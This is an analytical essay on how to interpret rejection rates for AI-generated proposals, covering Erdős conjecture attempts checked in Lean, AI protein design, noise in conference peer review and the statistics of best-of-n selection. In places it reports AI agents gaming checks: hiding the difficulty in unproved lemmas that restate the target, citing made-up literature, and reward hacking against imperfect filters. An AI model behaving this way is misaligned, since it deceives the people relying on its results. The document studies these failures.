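GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of roughly 200 attempts, and all 14 successes fell on five conjectures. It resolved one in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and the last two in one of three each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures. If each attempt had had the same 7% chance of success, the 14 successes would have fallen on about 13 different conjectures.

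For some of the remaining conjectures, p may be so close to zero that no realistic number of attempts would help. Cheap models can fail for the same reason, and then their low price per proposal doesn't help. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced the language model in their basic agent with smaller ones, the agent solved none of the nine Erdős problems.

The rejected proofs can show whether a search was getting close. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the best drafts from a sample of failed searches. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when they told it not to. In other drafts it relied on made-up results that it attributed to the literature. More attempts like these would add to the rejection count without bringing a proof closer.

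### What counts as one attempt

The rejection rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Tsoukalas and colleagues stopped a search after 3,000 sessions without a proof. If all 344 unsuccessful searches ran to that limit, they contained over a million sessions. AlphaProof Nexus's rejection rate is 97.5% per statement, but on that assumption it is more than 99.999% per session. Counting every draft that Lean rejected within a session would raise the rate further.

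Even the score of 2 out of 68 depends on a decision about the budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the benchmark software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts meant to stop at $300 spent $545 to $572. During this run the model also disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1931, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it had exceeded the limit. Under the budget the model actually had, the score would be 3 out of 68.

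### Unpublished failures

These projects chose their problems in advance and published how many the systems failed to solve. Most announcements of AI solutions are less informative. The mathematician Terence Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he also notes that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

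Suppose one laboratory solves 10 of 12 problems and another solves 10 of 1,000 similar ones. If both publish only their ten proofs, their records look equally good. Someone who only wants the proofs may not care about the difference, but anyone who wants to know how much work the next solution will take needs to know about the failures. The search view therefore can't be applied to a generator whose owner doesn't disclose its failures.

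On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Those numbers count successes, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model tried. Bloom's list of 68 conjectures helps a little, because he had fixed it before the release. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of them as solved, with or without AI, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. A quarter is an impressive share of such hard problems, but it doesn't show how many attempts or how much money the solutions took.

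Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a public database of AI attempts at open problems that includes failures. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed success rates of only 1% to 2% on Erdős problems in early 2026, with most of the successes on easier problems. Most of the attempts came from GPT-5.2 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

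On this database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Volunteers then add labels such as "incorrect", "trivial", "known" or "accepted", but some attempts have no review. A success rate based on the models' claims would therefore be much too high.

Controlled tests avoid most of these problems. In the second round of First Proof, which Tao describes, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them, and experts refereed the answers. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This result measures the four systems' combined coverage, not the success rate of any one of them.

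### When checking is the expensive step

First Proof cost little to run, but grading it took a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and that the organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system. Outside such projects, there may be no referees. Tao notes that the Erdős problems website holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that no expert has yet volunteered to verify a substantial number of them. Several submitters said they weren't qualified to judge the proofs.

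The usual solution is to put a cheap filter before the expensive check. Let h be the cost of the expensive check, and suppose it makes no mistakes. Only the share a of proposals that pass the cheap filter incur this cost, so the total per good survivor is (g + c + a·h) / (t·p). Since precision equals t·p / a, this is the same as

cost per good survivor = (g + c) / (t·p) + h / precision

In the earlier example, p is 0.1% and a good survivor costs $110. If an expert then reviews each survivor for $500, heavy rejection by the cheap filter makes the search affordable. With a perfect filter, a good proposal costs $610 in total. If the filter accepts 0.1% of bad proposals, the expert has to read two survivors for every good one, and the total is about $1,110. Without the filter, the expert has to read every proposal, and a good one costs about $500,000.

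Protein design has relied on this arrangement for several years. The aim is often to make a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, and only a laboratory test can show whether a design works. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. More recent campaigns test tens to hundreds, because software that predicts protein structures can reject most designs before anyone makes them.

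In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, Anthropic's Claude models ran whole design campaigns with existing open-source tools, and two outside laboratories tested the results. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, a hit rate of 27% including the failed campaigns. These figures exclude 120 designs for a target that clumped together during the tests. Counting those designs as failures would lower the rate to 25%.

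The 27% also excludes the candidates that the software rejected. The instructions required at least 350 candidate structures per target in each campaign, from which Claude chose 30 designs for the laboratory. At the average hit rate, about eight of those 30 would bind. That is at most slightly over 2% of all the candidates, although some of the untested ones might have bound too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence of binding across five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that 35 of 322 tested designs (10.9%) bound, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The 10.9% is therefore the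 hit rate of the whole pipeline and can't be attributed to GPT-6.2 alone.

The difficulty of the task matters as much here as in mathematics. In OpenAI's second experiment, the model only had to rewrite the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 designs bound. Results also vary by target. For a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. None of Claude's designs bound to another target, MBP. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports hit rates of "up to 63.5%" from a campaign with over a million candidates and 133 targets, but it is hard to learn much from that figure because a maximum over many targets can be high even if the typical rate is low.

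### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proof checkers come closest to the reliable, easy-to-run filter that the search view requires, but they only check a proof against its formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the Lean collection that supplied most of the statements for both Erdős projects. Its maintainers have fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended problem, in a collection that now has 7,559. They regularly run automated provers on it, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the statements.

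When real solutions are rare, a few mistranslated problems can account for a large share of the accepted proofs. A mistranslated conjecture is often much easier to prove than the original, for example because it omits a condition that everyone in the field takes for granted. If 2% of the 353 Erdős statements had been wrong in a way that made them easy to prove, AlphaProof Nexus would have produced about seven worthless proofs alongside its nine real ones, and Lean would have accepted them all. Measured against the original problems, the false-acceptance rate would have been about 2%, even though Lean had checked every proof correctly.

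Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had experts compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture each time the agent solved a problem. The agent's early proofs for two Erdős problems depended on an ambiguity in the word "density". After the team corrected the statements, the agent solved the corrected versions too. Such checks are practical because they are needed only for problems the agent has solved, which here meant a handful of statements instead of 353.

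Adamczewski did not repeat this check for the 147 OEIS conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved, and he thinks some of the statements are probably wrong. A second proof checker exposed one kind of defect, rejecting the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions were faulty. It also accepted two proofs on which the first checker had run out of resources, which brings the total to 144.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) suggests that formal proof closes the gap between accepted and meaningfully correct answers in Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems. Formal proof would close most of that gap, because Lean would have rejected the faulty mathematics. But Lean could still have accepted correct answers to the wrong question if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

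## The view that the rate describes the filter: evidence from peer review

A proof checker can accept every valid proof it receives, but most other filters have limited room. A conference programme has a fixed number of places, and a laboratory can test only so many designs. Once proposals outnumber places, the limit sets the rejection rate, and the quality of the proposals affects only which ones get in.

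The best evidence on such filters comes from large machine-learning conferences. They publish their acceptance rates, and one has twice had two committees judge the same papers.

### Quotas

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions and accepts the 250 best, and its reviewers rank papers perfectly.

| Good submissions | Rejection rate | Good accepted | Good rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
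| 50 | 75% | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| 200 | 75% | 200 | 0 | 80% |
| 500 | 75% | 250 | 250 | 100% |

The last batch contains ten times as many good papers as the first, but the rejection rate is the same. In the identity a = t·p + f·(1 − p), the quota fixes the acceptance rate (a), so when the share of good papers (p) rises, the acceptance rate for good papers (t) or for bad ones (f) has to fall. Laboratory pipelines behave similarly. In Shanehsazzadeh's protein experiment, Claude would have rejected over 90% of its candidates even if every one had worked, because each campaign sent only 30 designs per target to the laboratory.

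At real conferences, acceptance rates have barely changed while submissions have multiplied. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and presented 414 of them, or 24.7% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 it received 9,122 and accepted 25.6% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). ICML, a similar conference, grew from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. It accepted 26.6% of the 2026 papers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). AAAI, a broader AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

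A steady rate doesn't prove that there is a quota, because a fixed standard would also have produced it if the mix of good and bad papers had stayed the same. The ratings at ICLR, a third large conference, are evidence against a fixed standard. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report that only 13% of papers averaged 6 ("marginally above the acceptance threshold") or more in the first round of reviews in 2025, down from 21% in 2023. ICLR nevertheless accepted about 32% of reviewed papers in both 2024 and 2025. Part of the gap between ratings and acceptances closed during the discussion with authors, when reviewers raised 30% of the 2025 ratings and lowered 1.5%. But nobody knows how many reviewers raised a rating because the paper was going to be accepted anyway.

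The rate isn't perfectly constant. ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), although that share has a different denominator from the 32%. Rules can also change the rate. ICLR (2026) says its desk-rejection rate rose partly because it rejected every paper with confirmed hallucinated references. ICML rejected 497 submissions, regardless of their content, because an author had broken its rules by using a language model when reviewing other people's papers.

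### Thresholds

A filter without a quota has to set its own threshold, and AI reviewers set very different ones. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compares twenty language models on the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of them on the accept side of the scale, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, and 31% for human reviewers. Of 183 randomly drawn submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%, including none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

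The models reviewed the same papers, so the whole difference in rejection rate comes from the filter. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't help. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

The two versions agree much more about which papers are best. On a second set of 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73. When Guo had each version accept its own top 30%, their verdicts matched on 83% of papers, compared with 57% under the original ratings.

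Opus 5.5 is harsher than Opus 4.6 partly because it finds more faults. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in a neutral style, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. A higher rejection rate can therefore come from a more attentive reviewer, but it still describes the reviewer.

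Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection at rates from 17.5% to 100%. Published articles have flaws too, so some of the harshness may be fair. But when Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each manuscript, the models found only 17% to 60.5% of the planted flaws.

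### Two committees for the same papers

Reviewers also disagree with one another, and NeurIPS has measured how much. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about 10% of submissions and sent them to two separate committees. Both committees finished reviewing 166 of them. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They assigned each paper twice the usual number of reviewers, split the reviewers at random into two groups, and didn't tell them about the experiment.

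| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected or withdrawn in both | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate (a) | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement (d) | 25.9% | 23.0% |

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds moderate because most of the agreement is about papers that both committees rejected. Authors care more about the share of accepted papers that a second committee would have rejected.

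It follows from a and d. Let the two committees accept shares a₁ and a₂ of the papers, and let b be the share that both accept. The first committee alone accepts a₁ − b, and the second alone accepts a₂ − b. Together these are the disagreements:

d = (a₁ − b) + (a₂ − b)

The committees hand out a₁ + a₂ acceptances in total, which is 2a if a is their average rate. Each disagreement is an acceptance that the other committee would have refused, so

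share of acceptances that the other committee rejects = d / (2a)

For 2021 this gives 23.0% / (2 × 22.7%), or about 51%. A direct count gives the same result, as the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, and 203 of those 401 acceptances (50.6%) were for papers the other committee rejected. For 2014 the share is 49%. That experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee might repeat anywhere from 38% to 64% of acceptances.

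If two committees had accepted papers by lottery at the 2021 rate, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

Committees disagree more when selection is stricter. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's talks and spotlights, the top 3% of submissions, and agreed on only three. Of these picks, 89% were not shared by the other committee, compared with 97% if both had picked at random. If the committees had also accepted the rejected papers they had marked as borderline, the acceptance rate would have been 34% and the unshared portion 43%. A high rejection rate can thus come with a rather arbitrary selection, because a strict cutoff divides papers that reviewers can hardly tell apart.

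Some of the disagreement is harmless because it concerns borderline papers. Disagreement fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a split as agreement if one committee had marked its verdict as borderline. But on 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts.

### What the experiment leaves open

Even with two verdicts per paper, the share of good submissions remains uncertain. Assume that every paper is either good or bad, and that two equally strict committees make independent mistakes. Both then accept a share p·t² + (1 − p)·f² of the papers, which was 11.2% in 2021. Together with the acceptance rate, that makes two equations for three unknowns. Very different values solve them:

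| Good papers (p) | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 100% | 15% | 40% |
| 23% | 68% | 9% | 68% |
| 46% | 49% | 0% | 100% |

Each row reproduces the 2021 acceptance rate and the 2021 disagreement. In the first, few papers are good and the committees accept all of them along with many bad ones. In the last, nearly half are good and the committees turn away half of those. Real papers vary by degree instead of falling into two groups, which makes the question harder still. (The method does rule out some possibilities. No solution has more than 46% good papers or fewer than 9%.)

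One objection is that reviewers discuss papers and correct each other. Their scores do converge, with the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR 2025 paper rising from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterwards. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) finds nearly the same reliability for a single ICLR 2025 reviewer (0.327), and 0.663 for the average of about four.

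Discussion can make reviewers on the same committee agree more without bringing separate committees closer together. At NeurIPS 2021, reviewers within each committee moved toward a common view during discussion, but the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 to 0.586. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's score changes without adding new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more but the selection became slightly worse. Real rebuttals can contain new information, so this result doesn't show that discussion is useless.

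### What a rejection says about a paper

A rejection is more informative for very weak papers than for middling ones. Arbuzov and colleagues used ICLR's public ratings to estimate how much reviewers' opinions have in common, then simulated the conference. They define a paper's quality as the part of their opinions that its reviewers share, and call a paper good if it ranks in the top 32%. In their simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper at that line has a 40% chance of acceptance. A paper in the top tenth is rejected one time in four, up from one in eight in 2023.

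For papers between roughly the 38th and 99th percentiles of quality, chance differences between reviewers are larger than the typical distance to the acceptance cutoff. The weakest papers are far enough below the cutoff that they rarely get accepted by luck.

Between 2026 and 2027, the share of accepted papers that merited acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points, mostly because of the filter's design. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute only 0.7 points to noisier opinions. The rest comes from fewer reviews per paper and a scale with four ratings instead of six, which puts about a fifth of all papers in an exact tie at the cutoff. These figures come from a model, since nobody observes a paper's true quality, and the 2027 ratings are an early snapshot.

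Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the papers submitted to it had been cited. Review scores had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but real one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which by itself weakens a correlation.

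### Resubmission

Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and its chance of being accepted at least once grows with each attempt, in the same way as coverage. If committees decide independently, a borderline paper with a 40% chance at each has a 78% chance of getting in within three attempts. A weak paper with a 5% chance at each has a 14% chance.

The rejection rate of submissions can therefore be much higher than the rejection rate of papers. If every submission had a 25% chance of acceptance and every rejected paper were resubmitted until it was accepted, conferences would reject 75% of submissions but eventually publish every paper. In practice, Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared in other venues. Together with the 414 papers that NeurIPS presented, this means at least half of that year's submissions were eventually published,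 twice the conference's acceptance rate. Authors often improve a paper between attempts, so some of the later acceptances reflect those improvements.

Noise in peer review also affects what researchers write. Raffel (2026), in *Throwback Thursday*, argues that a career-minded researcher should write many papers of middling quality and resubmit each until it gets accepted by luck. This adds to reviewers' workload, which makes their verdicts more random and the strategy more attractive. An AI system that can write papers with little effort could easily follow the same strategy.

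### Reviewers with language models

If language models made reviewers much kinder or harsher, a conference's verdicts would depend on which software its reviewers used. Kim and colleagues studied a related question in a randomized experiment at ICML 2026. They compared a policy that banned reviewers from using language models with one that allowed models for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work.

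Kim and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy and moved a random 1,686 of them to the strict one. Papers under the strict policy had an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 26.5% for the rest, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. Both differences are well within what chance would produce. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

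The two groups competed for the same places, so a quota couldn't have hidden a difference between them. The comparison is a clean test of the policies but a much weaker test of the models, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used a model. Kim and colleagues also randomized some reviewers and ran a sample of their reviews through a detector of AI-written text, which classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy.

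The policies thus changed the share of AI-influenced text by only about 13 percentage points. Among the randomized reviewers, the difference in scores for the same paper was close to zero, with a 95% interval of about ±0.07 points. If the policy affected scores only through AI-written text, dividing that interval by 0.13 puts the effect of the text within roughly half a point in either direction. Half a point would matter a great deal for a borderline paper, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial effect.

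### Repeatability of AI reviews

AI reviewers can give the same paper different scores, even though consistency is one reason some conferences might prefer them. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had each model review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share was in the low thirties.

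Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, though Voss treats this result as a failure of basic reliability. If every paper were equally stable, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass for about 54% of papers. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Human reviewers are far less consistent with one another. Across more than 36,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

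A filter can also be consistent because it rejects everything. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade across four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra passed no submissions on the two main criteria combined, which makes it easy to be consistent on those verdicts.

The greater danger is that AI reviewers repeat the same mistakes. Averaging reviews works because independent errors cancel. If the errors of n reviewers correlate at r, the group is equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)·r) independent reviewers. With r at 0.3, eight reviewers are equivalent to 2.6, and adding more never raises the figure above 3.3. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found an effect of this size on 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models from different families scored papers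 only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, although a single model did about as well as a single human. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

The NeurIPS test would miss this problem. If two AI committees always reject the same good papers, d is zero and the selection looks flawless. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on the length of their reference lists. They add that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent errors may be better because no type of paper is then rejected everywhere. Resubmitting a good paper can eventually succeed when reviewers are inconsistent, but it doesn't help if they make the same mistake every time.

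King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with Guo's results, since a model can write excellent comments even if its cutoff changes with every new version.

### When good proposals are rare

Heavy rejection may also change how carefully people look. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. They had become used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

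Later work partly confirms this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer and found that most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that many misses happened because people were used to pressing the same button. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic luggage images and found that the effect remained even when people could correct their answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, but only 12% when the same cases appeared in a set where half had cancer.

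If the effect carried over to proposals, a weak generator would make its own filter worse. Suppose reviewers accept 93% of good proposals when half are good, but only 70% when one in a hundred is. A batch of 10,000 with 100 good proposals would then lose 30 of them instead of 7. The rate at which good proposals pass, t, would depend on the generator as well as the filter.

It's unclear how far this effect carries over from judging images to reviewing proposals. A peer reviewer spends hours on a paper and writes down reasons, which is very different from glancing at an image. A maintainer who skims dozens of mostly worthless bug reports in an evening is a closer match. A reviewer of mostly correct code is looking for rare bugs, so the same effect would let more bad proposals through rather than block good ones.

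Reading tasks have also produced evidence of the opposite reaction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to decide whether proposed scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. By analogy, a reviewer who rarely sees a good proposal might start accepting mediocre ones. Without experiments on real code or papers, even the direction of the effect is a guess.

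### Papers written by AI

Conferences for AI-written papers seem to offer a direct measure of the generator. Stanford researchers organized the best known, Agents4Science, in 2025 and required each paper's main author to be an AI system. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (Anand S, 2026) reports that the conference received 315 papers and had three AI systems review them, alongside some human reviewers. The organizers accepted 48, or about 15%.

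The similarity between this rate and the acceptance rate of a selective human conference means little, because the organizers chose how many papers to accept and the reviewers' own thresholds varied enormously. The web version of the same analysis, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, reports that the AI systems reached opposite conclusions on almost half the papers, though they stated maximum confidence in all 751 of their reviews. A different AI reviewer could have produced a very different rejection rate for the same papers.

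The submitters chose which papers to send, so the 315 were already selected from an unknown number of drafts. The same problem affects the first well-known success of an AI-written paper in human peer review. In 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sent three papers by its AI Scientist system to an ICLR workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company had selected those three from a larger number. Workshops also accept a much higher share of papers than main conferences do.

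These cases can show that some AI-written papers get past some reviewers. Comparing AI authors with human ones would require the same reviewers to judge papers by both without knowing which wrote each paper.

### Better than chance

Peer review still does better than chance. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analyzed 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, the median accepted paper ranks at the 75th percentile of quality and the median rejected paper at the 38th. At NeurIPS 2021, the second committee accepted 49% of the papers the first had accepted, but only 15% of those the first had rejected.

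A noisy filter can therefore still tell generators apart if each submits enough proposals. Subtracting the acceptance-rate identity for generator B from the one for generator A, with the same t and f for both, gives

difference in acceptance rates = (t − f) × (difference in p)

In the middle solution for NeurIPS 2021, t is 68% and f is 9%. If 40% of one system's papers are good and 20% of another's, the committees would accept about 33% of the first system's papers and 21% of the second's. Noise shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 12. A gap of that size would be hard to explain by luck with 500 papers from each system, but easy with 20.

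This comparison still works under a quota as long as the two systems supply only a small part of the submissions, because their papers then hardly affect the cutoff. If they supplied nearly all the submissions, the conference would still accept its usual quarter, and only the split of acceptances between the two systems would be evidence of their quality.

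## The view that heavy filtering rewards proposals that fool the filter

Comparing two systems by their acceptance rates can mislead if one produces proposals that exploit the filter's weaknesses. Heavy filtering adds to this risk because a filter keeps whatever scores well, including proposals that score well only by mistake.

Proposals that fool the filter can come to make up most of the accepted ones through selection or adaptation. In selection, the generator stays the same and the filter picks out the proposals it overrates. This happens even if the generator samples at random and has no information about the filter. In adaptation, the generator or the person using it learns from earlier decisions what passes and produces more of it. Researchers call both reward hacking.

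### How strongly a filter selects

Suppose a filter accepts 5% of all proposals and always gives the same verdict on the same proposal. Each accepted proposal then makes up 20 times as large a share of the output as it did of the input. The usual measure of selection, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of this factor over the output. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and

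selection pressure = log(1/a)

This comes to about 3.0 nats at an acceptance rate of 5% and 6.9 nats at 0.1%.

The measure gives the size of the filter's effect on the output but not its direction. The perfect, harsh and leaky filters from the opening section all exert 3.0 nats of pressure if their verdicts are fixed, although the first two output only good proposals and the leaky one outputs mostly bad ones. A lottery that accepts a random 5% has the same rejection rate but exerts no pressure. Committees that partly disagree fall in between, so log(1/a) is the maximum pressure for an acceptance rate of a.

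The factor 1/a also limits how much harm selection can do. If 0.1% of a generator's proposals happen to fool the filter, a filter that accepts 5% of proposals can raise their share to at most 2% of those accepted. If the filter accepts only 0.1%, every accepted proposal could be one that fools it. This limit doesn't apply when the generator adapts to the filter, because it can start making proposals it never made before.

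Best-of-n sampling selects a little less strongly than a threshold with the same rejection rate. Rank the generator's whole output by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. The winner of n draws then has the density n·u^(n − 1), as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner, so without ties

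selection pressure of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 20 this is about 2.05 nats. Best-of-20 also rejects 95% of proposals, but it must accept one from every batch, and about 36% of batches contain nothing from the top 5% of the generator's output. Reaching 3.0 nats takes about 54 draws per batch.

### Quality and error rise together

Suppose a proposal's score is its quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a filter accepts the top 5% of scores, the accepted proposals' scores average 2.92 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, about 1.46 standard deviations.

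| Acceptance rate | Selection pressure | Survivors' average quality | Survivors' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 nats | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| 5% | 3.0 nats | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | +2.38 | +2.38 |

In this example, a stricter filter passes better proposals, but their scores also overstate their quality by more. Someone who takes the scores at face value will be more disappointed as the filter gets stricter, but would still be wrong to relax it. When scores are noisier, error accounts for more of the survivors' high scores. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, the top 5% are only 0.92 better than average, and their scores overstate their quality by 3.69.

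### Rare but very large errors

The example is reassuring because very large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the score equals quality, except that a glitch gives a random 1% of proposals an enormous bonus.

| Acceptance rate | Survivors with the bonus | Survivors' average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | +0.79 |
| 5% | 20% | +1.72 |
| 2% | 50% | +1.33 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

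Stricter filtering helps at first and then does harm. At an acceptance rate of 1%, all the accepted proposals passed because of the glitch, and they are no better than the average proposal.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-n sampling, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner's expected quality rises towards the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of size, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t errors, it eventually returns to the generator's average.

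An extreme score requires high quality, a large error or both. If errors are normally distributed, each extra unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so some of the score almost certainly comes from quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100, so the score gives hardly any information about quality.

Even normal errors can be harmful if scores are noisiest for the worst proposals. The most extreme scores then tend to go to bad proposals, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In a simulation of this case by Gui and colleagues, the score ranked pairs of proposals correctly 83% of the time, but quality still fell when n became large. A filter's accuracy on average is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy among the highest scores, which is where best-of-n selections come from. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top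 1% of scores almost half the time.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Extra samples eventually stop helping when a filter only accepts or rejects proposals, but they can make the result worse when the filter ranks them. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They treated a learned "gold" reward model as the truth and optimized against a different one. As they optimized harder, the gold reward eventually fell.

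Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the decline occurs for tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. If scores are normal, the highest of n draws lies roughly at

average + spread × √(2 log n)

where the spread is the standard deviation. The average dominates when n is small, and the spread dominates when n is large.

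| Wrong answers' average score | Wrong answers' spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than for correct answers | Smaller | Keeps rising |
| Lower | Larger | Rises, then falls |
| Higher | Smaller | Falls, then rises |
| Higher | Larger | Keeps falling |

The second row is the dangerous one, because a small test would suggest that sampling more is a good idea. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of draws at which the wrong answers catch up:

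n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with spreads of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000, and few people would ever see the decline. Small differences between reward models can therefore determine whether overoptimization is a practical problem.

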